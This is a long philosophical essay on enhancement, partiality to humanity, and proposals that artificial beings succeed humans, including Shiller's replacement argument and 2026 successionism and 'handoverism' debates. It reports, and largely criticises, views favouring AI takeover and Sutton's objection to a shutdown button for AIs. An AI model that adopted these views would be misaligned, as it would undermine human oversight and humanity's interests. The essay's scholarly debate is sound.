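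Williams thought the preference for humans needs no further defence. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they do all they can to rescue them, and the fact that the victims are human is reason enough. He believed that racists, by contrast, look for further reasons to support their prejudice. Pugh and colleagues reply that a racist could treat race as a basic reason too. Humans may have avoided justifying their prejudice only because no other creature has been able to understand it and complain. Rescue also seems far less urgent if the people in the building are permanently unconscious, which suggests that the rescuers care about persons, meaning beings with capacities such as autonomy and self-awareness, rather than about members of a species.

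The paper's own account of partiality to humanity borrows from Thomas Hurka's defence of partiality to one's nation. Hurka bases national partiality on a shared history and the good it produced. Former SS soldiers have a shared history, but it was evil and gives them no reason to favour each other. A perfect clone of a man's wife would have all her good qualities but no history with him, so he would have no reason to favour the clone. Humanity seems to meet both conditions. Together, humans developed the capacities that separate them from other animals, and they produced science, art and a great deal of welfare. Someone who believes that human history has done more harm than good cannot use this argument, but most people don't believe that.

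It is less clear how strong the resulting reasons are. The paper suggests that a rescuer who can save either a human or a benevolent extraterrestrial may save the human, with partiality as a tie-breaker. It also suggests that people may save humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilisation, at least up to a point. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a tie-breaker matters only when the two options are otherwise about equal. The comparison with families would support the stronger claim, but family members have close relationships, and Hurka himself thinks that partiality is weaker among people who have never interacted.

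Partiality towards one's own kind may be easier to justify when the choice is about which beings to create. Nobody is harmed by never coming into existence, so parents who have human children instead of posthuman ones override nobody's claim. Even a fairly weak preference for one's own kind might then justify their choice. Pugh and colleagues accept that such a preference could justify refusing to replace humans with superior posthumans, even if the replacement would be impartially better.

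The objection again doesn't apply to gradual change. On some theories of personal identity, a woman of eighty is the same person as a girl of six even if she remembers nothing of being six, because she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being six. A similar chain could connect humans with posthumans who have little in common with them. If shared history is what matters, and it continues unbroken, the posthumans at the end of the chain are our own kind too.

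### Existing goods and hypothetical ones

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, because he thinks it would stop people caring about much of what they now value. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies explains the worry with one of Agar's examples, the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. In the film, aliens turn humans into "pod people", who have no emotions and are content without them. Agar doesn't think being a pod person is objectively bad, but he thinks a human would be making a mistake to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards.

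Agar also distinguishes the external goods of an activity, such as the prize money in chess, from its internal goods, which come only from taking part. A radically enhanced player might win far more prizes but lose much of what human players find in the game. He fears that enhancement could also drive couples apart. If one partner enhances, their shared interests may come to seem childish to her, and if both do, their new interests may diverge.

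Michael Hauskeller similarly complains that the endless pursuit of enhancement shows too little gratitude for what people already have, and he quotes Voltaire's saying that the better is the enemy of the good. Both philosophers think enhancement gives up goods people are sure of for goods they can only imagine.

Davies thinks that Agar puts too much weight on the human species. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though ruthless capitalists are human. For Davies, how much a loss matters depends on how important the value is to the person who might lose it. Agar's predictions also seem too gloomy to him. A couple who love music would probably still love it after both were enhanced, even if Bach began to bore them. And when one partner has dementia, the relationship changes greatly without losing its value. Davies concludes that radical cognitive enhancement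 should make many people hesitate, but that someone who cares less about her present relationships, or dislikes who she is, may reasonably go ahead. He does not think the same worry applies to radical life extension.

These arguments compare enhancement with a present that would otherwise stay as it is. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, objects that other technologies are changing the present anyway. He grants the conservative principle and draws the opposite conclusion:

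1. We ought to maintain our current set of values, even if a future set might be superior.
2. Giving priority to biomedical enhancement can help to maintain them against threats from other technologies.
3. So we ought to give priority to biomedical enhancement.

The threats he has in mind come from automation. Work gives many people mastery, status and a sense of contributing, and a basic income would replace only the wages. A hospital that buys robotic surgeons may get better results, but its human surgeons lose the skill they built their lives around. The hospital could instead invest in drugs that steady their hands and help them concentrate. In government, officials may defer to algorithms that nobody affected can understand. In Massachusetts, for example, software flagged driving-licence photographs that looked suspiciously similar and automatically sent letters cancelling the licences.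 Cognitive enhancement and education together might help citizens keep up. In private life, people have less to achieve when machines do everything for them.

A conservative might prefer to resist both automation and enhancement. Danaher agrees this would be ideal but doubts it is possible, because commercial and political pressure for automation is so strong. He also considers the objection that automation may advance too fast for enhancement to keep up, and answers that a greater threat makes enhancement more urgent. That is true only if enhancement has a reasonable chance of working. If no drug or implant could keep a surgeon competitive with robots, prioritising enhancement would not preserve the surgeon's role.

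His argument also changes what the conservative is trying to preserve. Enhanced surgeons would keep surgery as a human career by becoming less like the humans who used to practise it. Pugh and colleagues' example of Charles has the same structure on a small scale. When people can keep their practices only by changing their nature, value conservatism doesn't determine which they should preserve.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

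The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), goes much further and argues that humans should make way for artificial beings. His argument has five main premises:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
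3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this affects who those future beings are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support much better lives if people devoted them to artificial creatures instead of humans.
5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.

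He concludes that once such creatures are possible, humans should engineer their own extinction and leave the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide, and he does not want to stop anyone from having natural children. Each generation could be smaller than the last, or have artificial children instead of natural ones, and the last humans would have those artificial children for company. He claims that replacement would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty.

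Shiller defends the third premise most carefully. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving a ruined climate to later generations. But the policies that ruin the climate also affect which people are born, so most of the victims would never have existed without those policies. If their lives are still worth living, the policies did not make them worse off. Shiller infers that we act wrongly because we choose a future with less well-being over one with more. In that case, it also seems wrong to turn down a much better future that would require little sacrifice from us. He adds that most policies with distant effects do some harm, and we could hardly justify any of them if benefits to future people did not count.

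Shiller answers three objections:

- Imperfections may make life richer. He replies that designers could include whichever imperfections do so, and that humans are very unlikely to have exactly the right ones already.
- Humans might perfect themselves instead. He thinks it would probably be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space.
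- Humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could vary far more, and that a few small human communities would be enough to keep the species going.

Value conservatism can accept the first two premises and even the fourth. It rejects the third as Shiller states it, because the Future Beneficence Principle weighs only the well-being of future generations against costs to ourselves. If humanity has particular value, its end is a further loss even when nobody's life goes worse. Shiller invites sceptics to show that our value cannot easily be replaced. But he looks for a quality that artificial beings could not have, and finds only naturalness, which he dismisses as arbitrary. Cohen argues that a thing can be irreplaceable, as the museum's Tintoretto is, without having a quality that a replacement could not have.

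This answer is limited because sufficiently large gains override Cohen's bias, and Shiller imagines a utopia that might last indefinitely. His small human communities would also preserve the species, so a conservative would have to explain why humanity needs billions of members. The loss of most human cultures is probably a better reason to object, since a few villages could not keep thousands of languages alive.

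Premise five is also open to doubt. Pugh and colleagues observe that Cohen's view seems to favour extending existing lives over creating new generations. If medicine could keep people healthy for centuries, a quiet extinction would require them to give up treatment they might want, and the burden on living people would no longer be small.

Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, considers a genetic argument for a similar conclusion and argues against it. Under Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, parents should choose, among the children they could have, the one with the best prospects. If humanity as a whole had a corresponding duty towards its descendants, it should create posthumans, perhaps even if this led to its own extinction. Rueda raises three objections. First, large parts of the population would refuse to take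 part, and the transition could divide societies. Second, the generations living through the transition would bear heavy burdens for posthumans who might never exist. Third, people now do not know what posthumans would value, so they may be planning a future that posthumans would not want.

Shiller's assumptions make the first two less serious, since he calls for replacement only if it can be done voluntarily and with little sacrifice. The third is harder for him to avoid. His designers could know what their creatures valued by choosing those values themselves, but the creatures would then be less free to set their own aims.

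People can want artificial descendants without wanting humanity to go extinct. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. That is a reason to add new beings to the world, and humans could still live alongside them.

### Who has to object?

People who agree that human extinction would be terrible may disagree about why, and their reasons matter when judging a peaceful replacement like Shiller's. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as philosophers distinguish dying from being dead. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but there are three main positions on what else matters.

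Equivalence views say that human extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. On these views, nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided not to have children. Further-loss views say that the absence of humans would also be bad because of what would be missing. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. Derek Parfit thought that the difference between losing 99 per cent of humanity and losing everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and losing 99 per cent. Pro-extinctionist views say that it would be better if humans no longer existed, usually because of the suffering in human lives or the damage humans do to other species. Most pro-extinctionists still oppose killing anyone.

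Further-loss views differ about what would be lost. For some utilitarians, it is the well-being of future people, who could number at least 10⁵⁸ if digital minds spread through the universe. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler points to human singing, friendship, jokes and family celebrations, and argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last. Artificial successors could supply the well-being, but they could not continue human family life unless they were very like humans.

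Applied to replacement, the classification gives the following results:

| View | If the successors kill everyone | If humans die out freely and happier beings succeed them |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Objects to the deaths and suffering | Has no objection |
| Further loss of well-being | Objects to the deaths, but large enough gains could outweigh them | Has no objection, and may welcome it |
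| Further loss of human ways of life | Objects to the deaths and to what ends with them | Objects |
| Pro-extinctionist, in most versions | Objects to the deaths | Welcomes the end of humans, but may not welcome the successors |

Someone who objects only to killing has a very strong case against a violent takeover but none against Shiller's plan, which kills no one. To oppose every form of replacement, one has to show that it would involve a loss that better successors could not make up for. Value conservatism and partiality to humanity are two attempts to identify such a loss.

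Different definitions of "human" can obscure these disagreements. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count descendants of comparable moral status as human even if they are not biological. Under these definitions, an artificial superintelligence could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing "human extinction". Torres therefore suggests that some views that seem to oppose extinction are pro-extinctionist if "human" means our species.

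### Successionism in 2026

Successionism, the view that humanity should or may give way to a worthier kind of being, now has supporters well outside philosophy. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. When former congressman Brad Carson said there that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

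Versions of the view have existed in the industry for years. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, repeats a report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. More recently, the journalist Jasmine Sun spent time among AI developers in Silicon Valley. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a summary of an interview with her, says a smaller group hold "successionist-lite" views, meaning they don't mind, or would even prefer, a future run by AIs.

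Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, is among the most prominent defenders of replacing humans. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that biological extinction is not the point, because human understanding and consciousness could go on without "meat humans". In a later interview for a *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaved. He also says there is nothing sacred about human DNA.

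The comparison with children supports part of what Sutton wants. If AIs are persons, their makers may owe them the freedom to form their own values, as Schwitzgebel and Garza argue. But giving children that freedom does not mean allowing them to kill their parents. Sutton's hope that consciousness would continue also depends on the successors being conscious.

The economist Robin Hanson defends artificial successors on evolutionary grounds. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he argues that AIs are literally our descendants, because in the general theory of Darwinian selection a descendant is anything that resembles an earlier thing because of that thing's influence, and that tends to produce more things of the same sort. Genes are one way of passing on this resemblance. Hanson says that culture has driven human evolution more than genes have for hundreds of thousands of years, and that AIs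 are inheriting as much of human culture as they can.

Hanson thinks some descendants deserve more support than others. The best candidates inherit more of our features, need our help, do little harm to other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread in many circumstances. So a successor has to be adaptive, and even a wise and happy one would be a poor heir if its line soon died out. He also expects values to keep changing with or without AI, so excluding AI would not preserve present values.

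That last point is a good reply to people who oppose AI successors only because their values might differ from ours, since distant human descendants might have very different values too. It is a weaker reply to the arguments from organic change and partiality, under which values may drift but should not break suddenly. Calling something a descendant also doesn't show that anyone should care about it. Hanson accepts that a pebble set moving by another pebble is technically its descendant, though not a very valuable one. One reader of the post replied that people rarely care about descendants as such, because they are attached to particular human beings and to humanity. Adaptive descendants may also not be worthy ones, since the beings that spread furthest might have little joy in their lives.

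Some people in the industry publicly reject the idea of succession. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, OpenAI head Sam Altman wrote in May that the company wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". In 2017, he had written that humans would either merge with machines or start digital intelligence off and then fade away.

A related dispute concerns "handoverism", or planning to let AIs take charge. *Being Against Handoverism*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak both reject it. Mowshowitz argues that AI companies nevertheless have no better plan, and that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligent AI. People could survive a handover and live under AI rulers, but they might no longer be able to prevent their own replacement.

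### Replies to successionism

Supporters of succession tend to treat a preference for humans as a prejudice, as Page did with Musk. Musk replied that he was pro-human and liked humanity. A better answer is the argument from partiality, which holds that people may favour those with whom they share a valuable history without thinking them superior. This answer is weaker if AIs count as part of that history. Pugh and colleagues say that only humans took part in developing the capacities that set humans apart, but an AI that inherited human culture and then worked alongside people for several centuries would also share a history with them.

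Another reply is that successors might have no experiences at all. If so, a future full of brilliant machines would contain no well-being. Shiller calls it very reasonable to hold that we can never know whether we have created a mind. In favour of artificial minds, he argues that artificial parts might do the work of neurons and that creatures built from them would behave as we do. Their behaviour would put considerable pressure on us to believe that they have experiences like ours.

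Uncertainty about whether artificial successors would have experiences weakens the case for replacing humanity but does not settle it. Suppose that a human future would be worth 1, and that an artificial one would be worth *k* if the successors had experiences, which has probability *p*, and nothing otherwise. Replacement then has the higher expected value only when *p* × *k* > 1. At a probability of one in ten, the artificial future would have to be more than ten times as good. Somebody who expects it to be a million times as good would still replace humanity, despite a 90 per cent risk of leaving the universe with no one to enjoy it. Most people would probably reject that gamble, but they would need a reason besides expected value, such as not staking everything on one outcome. The objection from uncertainty also depends on present ignorance, which, as Shiller warns, a better understanding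 of minds could remove. Opponents who had relied on that objection alone would then have none left.

Another question is who gets to decide. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton want to play dice with humanity's future and that this should be a crime. His objection would hold even if the successors were conscious and happy, because most of the people at risk never agreed to take that risk. Shiller could accept the objection, since he opposes imposing replacement on anyone. It is a much more serious problem for a company that builds possible successors without people's consent.

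*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a different sort of criticism by explaining why the idea is spreading. Kulveit argues that people find the dangers of AI painful to think about, particularly alongside its rapid progress, and so welcome a view that relieves the tension. Successionism does this by presenting the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Kulveit therefore expects cultural evolution to produce successionist ideologies and help them spread.

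This might explain the view's appeal, but it cannot show that the view is false, since people can believe something true because it comforts them. Shiller suspects that the preference for humans also reflects a bias, in which attachment to our own existence affects us as attachment to our own sex or race does. If such explanations refuted beliefs, they would refute both sides. Kulveit's account does suggest that successionism could become popular among AI developers whether or not it is true, so its popularity among them is poor evidence for it.

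## What is owed to the dead and to inherited cultures?

The case for partiality to humanity drew on a history that humans share. Most of the people who made that history are dead, and some of them gave up a great deal for descendants they would never meet. If the living owe them something in return, a civilisation deciding whether to remake itself has to consider the dead as well as its own members and the beings who might come after them.

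### Burke, Jefferson and Madison

The politician and writer Edmund Burke gave this idea its best-known form in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He described society as a partnership in science, art and virtue, and concluded that the partners must include the dead and the unborn because no single generation can achieve the partnership's aims. He compared the living to people who hold an estate for life and may use and repair it but not ruin it. Burke still allowed for change, because he thought that a state with no way of changing could not preserve itself.

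Thomas Jefferson had taken a very different view a year earlier, in a letter to James Madison. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have the right to use it and enjoy its produce without damaging it, and that the dead have no powers or rights over it. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in just under nineteen years. He took this as the limit of a generation's authority and concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after nineteen years.

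Someone with a usufruct may use the property but not ruin it, so Jefferson's living generation still has duties, though it owes them to its successors rather than to the dead. A posthuman civilisation that accepted his view would be free to abandon every human institution, but not to burn libraries that later beings might want.

Madison replied that the living have a free title only to the earth in its natural state. He argued that the dead improved it, and that people who enjoy the improvements take on a debt they can settle only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to them. A debt for benefits is easier to understand than a partnership between generations, although the living did not ask for the benefits or agree to join the partnership.

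### Unfinished business

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, defend a modern argument of Madison's kind, which they first published in 2020 as *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*. They are arguing against people who accept what Derek Parfit called the No Complainants Claim, that an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone whom it wrongs. On that view, it is hard to see what would be wrong with extinction if everyone alive freely chose it, since people who are never born cannot complain. Kaczmarek and Beard look for complainants in the past:

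1. Jeff, through no fault of his own, desperately needs a liver transplant. A stranger called Michael gives him part of his liver, though he has no duty to, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. He seems to have wronged Michael.
2. More generally, suppose that someone makes a great sacrifice beyond what duty requires, and reasonably judges that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. A beneficiary who fails to promote that good wrongs the benefactor.
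3. People in the past made sacrifices of this kind for later generations.
4. Human extinction would cut short the good that those sacrifices made possible.
5. So bringing about extinction would wrong people in the past, even if everyone alive had agreed to it.

The wrong is not always decisive, because there may be strong enough reasons on the other side.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) denies that a beneficiary can betray a benefactor's trust when they have no prior agreement. She thinks that if she gave her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they would set up a college fund for their children, and they spent it on a new kitchen, they would betray no trust. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray a trust but may be justified, since giving up a kitchen they badly want would be a sacrifice of their own. On their account, a benefactor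 trusts people to respond to moral reasons, not to obey her wishes.

Finneron-Burns also asks how much good has to come of a sacrifice before it counts as worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that worthwhileness is a matter of degree. Whether the beneficiary has an actual obligation depends on how much more worthwhile he could make the sacrifice, what he would have to give up to do so, and how willing he is to bear such burdens anyway. Nobody can, by making a sacrifice, oblige another person to give up more than she did.

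Another objection is that the argument treats being created with a good life as a benefit, which many of its opponents would deny. Kaczmarek and Beard point to the gratitude people feel towards Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed orders during false alarms in the Cold War and may have prevented a nuclear exchange. Most people now alive would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so Petrov and Arkhipov did not make them better off. If their gratitude still makes sense, existing must have been good for the people who feel it. That is plausible, although someone could also be grateful just because the world is a better place.

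The argument covers fewer people than Burke's partnership did. A labourer whom a king forced to build a canal had no choice, so he made no sacrifice beyond duty and, unlike a volunteer, has no unfinished business on this account. He may have other claims, such as a claim to an honest record of what happened to him. Most of the dead have no unfinished business either, because they lived their lives without making such a sacrifice.

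### Can anyone wrong the dead?

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it comes we no longer exist. If he was right, nobody is left to suffer when the living waste an inheritance. The liver donor case does not answer this argument, since Michael is presumably still alive when Jeff starts drinking. But if Michael had died the week before, Jeff's conduct would seem about as bad, which suggests that the wrong does not depend on Michael being alive to mind it.

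One explanation, from the philosopher George Pitcher, is that the victim is the person as she was when alive. Suppose a woman spends forty years compiling a dictionary, and a careless heir burns the only copy the day after her funeral. Nothing happens to her then, but the fire makes it true that all along she was giving her life to work that would come to nothing. This seems to be a misfortune for her even though she never learned of it. People who think only experiences can make a life go badly will reject this explanation.

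They might still accept a duty on a different basis. The living want others to respect their wills and finish their work, and they can hardly expect this if they ignore the wills of people who died before them. This reason might be weaker or stronger for posthumans. A posthuman who expects to live for ten thousand years has less need of executors, but if she expects better-designed successors to replace her, she has good reason to want a custom of respecting predecessors.

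### What would posthumans have to do?

Duties to the dead could require posthumans to continue human projects, to remember them, or only to avoid destroying their results without good reason.

Madison's version would require the living to carry out the wishes of the dead, and so to continue their projects. Kaczmarek and Beard's version would require the living only to promote the good that the sacrifices of the dead made possible, even if the dead wanted something else. If medieval masons gave their lives to a cathedral so that people could worship in it, posthumans without any religion would not have to build its missing tower. They might owe more to the volunteers in a dangerous vaccine trial, because those volunteers wanted to free people from a disease, and posthumans could still recognise that as a good.

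Kaczmarek and Beard's argument is much less useful to preservationists than it first appears, because it is directed against a future with nobody in it, whereas Shiller recommends replacing humans with artificial beings. If only the resulting good counts, Shiller could say that a lasting utopia of artificial beings would make past people's sacrifices more worthwhile than any human future could. A preservationist might answer that the principle concerns a good that *the beneficiary* achieves, and that past people made their sacrifices for human descendants. But humans who built such a utopia would arguably have achieved something great themselves, so the principle's wording does not settle the dispute.

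Another answer is that humanity has a value of its own that successors could fail to carry on. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Kaczmarek and Beard quote, imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives, but it has lost its sense of history, its traditions and the relationships between parents and children, which were much of what seemed valuable about humanity. The case is a good reason to care about more than survival, but it doesn't clearly favour humans. Posthumans who remembered their human forebears and brought up children in some of their traditions would preserve more of what Frick's world lacks than humans who had forgotten everything.

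Remembering would probably take a posthuman civilisation little effort. Since a heavy burden is one of the things that can excuse a beneficiary, posthumans would have little excuse for forgetting. But remembering is no substitute for making good use of a gift. Jeff would still have wronged Michael if he had put up a plaque to him and then drunk himself to death.

The duty not to destroy things without reason is the least demanding and the easiest to defend. Jefferson could accept it for the sake of later generations, and so could an Epicurean. It would rule out carelessness but rarely stop a transition, since people who want to replace something usually have a reason. Even this duty might become a burden if every generation added to what the next had to look after.

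### Why follow a tradition?

The dead leave behind traditions as well as goods and unfinished work, and it is not obvious why anybody should keep to those traditions. Scheffler describes a dilemma in *The Normativity of Tradition* (2010). The fact that people did something in the past cannot by itself be a reason to do it again. But if a tradition embodies good values, people can act on those values directly, and the tradition seems to add nothing.

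Scheffler thinks the dilemma overlooks a lot. God and the Good Life's *Scheffler*, part of a philosophy course at the University of Notre Dame, reprints long passages in which he gives twelve reasons for keeping to a tradition. Several are practical. Traditions coordinate people, save them from having to think everything through afresh, and store more experience than anyone could gain in one lifetime. Other reasons are personal. Someone may be loyal to a grandparent who cared about a custom, or a tradition's values may have become part of who they are.

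Scheffler's most original suggestions concern time. People can make a home in space and return to it, but they can't return to any part of the past, so they have no home in time. A man who has the same coffee and pastry at the same café each morning makes up for this a little, because the routine gives him a stretch of time that feels like his own. A tradition does the same on a larger scale. Someone who keeps a festival does what others did before her birth and will do after her death. She becomes part of what he calls a custodial chain, a line of people who have each undertaken to preserve certain values and pass them on.

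Kumar (2018) argues in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value* that Scheffler's account explains why people value traditions for their own sake, but not why it would be rational to do so. A shared day of rest benefits everyone who observes it, but that makes the tradition valuable as a means, and another means might work just as well. The experience stored in a tradition is useful only insofar as it helps people deal with new situations, many of which have no precedent. Kumar does not consider this a refutation, because Scheffler deliberately left open whether traditions can bind anyone.

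The gap matters more for posthumans than for people now. An enhanced society could design better conventions, and its members' own memories might reach back further than most traditions. If they lived for many centuries, they might also feel less need for something that outlasts them. The reasons of loyalty and identity would still apply to posthumans who had grown up in a tradition. But Scheffler accepts that a tradition gives its participants reasons that outsiders may not share. A posthuman could therefore agree with everything he says about humans and have no traditions of her own to keep.

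### Preserving a culture by letting it change

In *Immigration and the significance of culture*, Scheffler (2009) considers whether anyone has a right to keep a culture as it is. Immigration changes both newcomers and their hosts, and he thinks attempts to prevent this are misguided. In his view, immigrants have no general right to resist the changes that life in a new society demands, and the host society has no general right to restrict immigrants to preserve its national culture.

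This is because people keep a culture going by applying its practices to circumstances their founders never met, which means deciding what matters in them and letting other parts go. Cooks adopt new ingredients, and religious scholars have to decide how their law applies to electricity. People who were prevented from making such decisions would be left repeating old forms that had less and less to do with their lives. Scheffler holds that preserving a culture legitimately means extending it creatively, and that people need ordinary freedom and a fair share of resources to do this, not special cultural rights.

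He makes an exception for a country's public political culture. A state has to conduct its business in some language and under some laws, so it cannot treat its own political culture as just one among many, and the pressure this puts on minorities is not unjust in itself.

That conclusion seems acceptable when immigrants can learn the public language and have full access to opportunities, as Scheffler says they should. It would be much less acceptable if posthumans conducted public life in a language like the one Bostrom imagines at the 170th birthday, which no unenhanced human could follow. Humans would still be formally free to extend their cultures, but they would have to change their brains to take part in the wider society.

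### Taylor and Habermas on survival

Charles Taylor argues in *The Politics of Recognition* that people may ask for more than ordinary freedom. His main example is Quebec, where laws to protect French barred francophones and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, required firms with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in any other language.

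Many liberals object that a state should not favour one view of the good life over another. Taylor says the laws protecting French aim to ensure that there will be people in the future who want to use it, so defending them to these liberals as a way to preserve a public resource, like clean air, that anyone may use would miss their aim. Such policies "actively seek to create members of the community". He thinks a society with this goal can still be liberal if it respects minorities and never infringes fundamental rights such as free speech and due process. He considers the right to put up a shop sign in the language of one's choice less important than these, so a government with a strong enough reason may restrict it.

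The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1994) replied in *Multiculturalism*, the expanded edition of the same book. He agrees that cultures need protection, because people form their identities within them. Equal rights may therefore require subsidies and self-government, and indigenous peoples can also make special claims based on how the majority took their country. But he holds that this protection is for the culture's members, not "a kind of preservation of species by administrative means".

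Habermas argues that the comparison with species fails because cultures reproduce differently. Protecting whales' food and breeding grounds gives them what they need. A culture continues only if the people who grow up in it are convinced of its worth, and they must be free to reject it. A state that guaranteed a culture's survival would take away that freedom, which people need in order to make a heritage their own. Habermas also doubts that guarantees would work. Nineteenth-century urban culture preserved some of its features only by transforming itself, and he thinks that rigid forms of life decay in modern conditions.

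Taylor's policies are not quite the guarantee that Habermas describes. A child who goes to a French school in Quebec can still learn English, move to Toronto and give up French. A state also cannot avoid influencing what children value, since it has to teach them in some language. Habermas seems right about permanent guarantees, but that still allows a government to improve a culture's chances of survival, provided that people remain free to leave that culture.

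His objection becomes far stronger when one generation can design the next. A posthuman Quebec might build a love of French into its children's brains, so French could last as long as they did. Habermas later objected to parents choosing their children's genes, partly because it could stop children from seeing their lives as their own to shape.

The same point applies to designers who want a fresh start. If they made successors incapable of taking an interest in human cultures, those successors would not be freely rejecting them. Each generation can accept or reject a culture only if it has the chance to learn it. Habermas's argument therefore implies that opponents of preservation also have a duty to pass on at least some of the old cultures in a form that someone could take up.

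### When does a culture end?

If cultures survive by changing, it is hard to say what would count as a culture ending. *Rethinking Culture* (Patten 2011) starts from the problem that no set of beliefs or values belongs to all the members of a culture and to nobody else. Members disagree, outsiders share many of their views, and everyone's views shift. If a culture ended whenever people gave up its central beliefs, Quebec's would have ended in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Quiet Revolution transformed its values and institutions, but most people would say that it changed.

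Patten takes from the philosopher Will Kymlicka the natural suggestion that a culture continues when its own members choose the changes to it, and ends when outsiders impose them. He tests this with the case of Misael, a legendary archer among the Machiguenga people of the Peruvian Amazon. Misael moves his family to the river port of Boca Manu for its better school, though his skill is of little use there and he has to take menial work. His children will grow up speaking Spanish among people of many backgrounds. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will disappear through its own members' choices.

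Patten concludes that a culture continues as long as its existing members control the institutions that form the next generation, including families, schools, workplaces and the media. They have control if they hold most of the important positions in these institutions, or if most of the other participants already come from the culture. Quebecers brought up the generation that made the Quiet Revolution, and that generation brought up the next. In Boca Manu, by contrast, people from outside Misael's culture run nearly everything beyond his home.

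Patten defines a culture much as many biologists define a species, by descent within a separate line rather than by a list of traits. His account also allows a culture to branch. In 1800, the cultures of France and of French Canada were plainly different, but both continued the French culture of 1600. So posthumans and humans who stayed as they are could both continue the same culture.

On the gentle path to enhancement, then, a culture could survive the end of the human species. If parents in Quebec enhanced their children and still ran the schools, the children would continue Quebec's culture however strange their tastes became. The same would be true of uploads who raised newcomers of their own.

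Artificial successors are a more difficult case. On Patten's account, a culture continues in them only if its members control how it is passed on. Inheriting its contents, as Hanson thinks AIs are doing, is not enough. If a single firm trained the successors on texts from every culture at once, speakers of a small language would have about as much influence on the result as Misael has on the town's school. Their stories might survive in the successors, but their culture would have ended, unless later beings set out to revive it from what remained.

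Continuity in Patten's sense may also be too easy to achieve. After ten generations of unbroken upbringing, posthumans in Quebec might have no French, no memory of Canada and no interest in either. Patten would still count them as continuing the culture, since no one else ever took over the upbringing. They would not meet the higher standard of Scheffler's custodial chain, in which each person undertakes to preserve something.

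Whether the arrival of posthumans looks like replacement depends partly on what a person wants carried on. The Philosophical Salon's *How Not to Be Replaced* draws on Scheffler's view that people rely on the generations that will take their place and don't usually dread them. It would be hard to find much motivation for cancer research or for training young rabbis if nobody were going to continue the work. Posthuman heirs could continue cancer research without having much in common with humans, as long as they still got cancer. To continue the work of the rabbis, some of them would have to care about the texts, argue over them, and be free to stop.

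## Can too much preservation stall a transition?

Habermas warned that a state which guaranteed a culture's survival would take away the freedom its members need to make that culture their own. A whole civilisation might similarly lose the ability to become anything else if it protected enough of what it already had, or gave the protectors enough power.

Stated that loosely, the charge of over-preservation is hard to assess, because keeping most things blocks nothing. The Tintoretto stands in the way of a transition only if somebody needs the wall. A useful version of the claim has to specify what people keep, which change this holds up, and how. There are at least five candidates:

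| What people keep | What it can hold up | How |
|---|---|---|
| Living people, with no limit of age | New people and ideas gaining influence | The holders of important positions never leave |
| Valuable things in many different hands | Changes that affect all of them | Each holder can refuse |
| Anything that takes up land, matter or energy | Projects that need the same resources | Less is left over |
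| Records and monuments | The making of new things | Looking after old things takes time and attention |
| Inherited values and laws | Whatever those values rule out | Institutions go on enforcing them |

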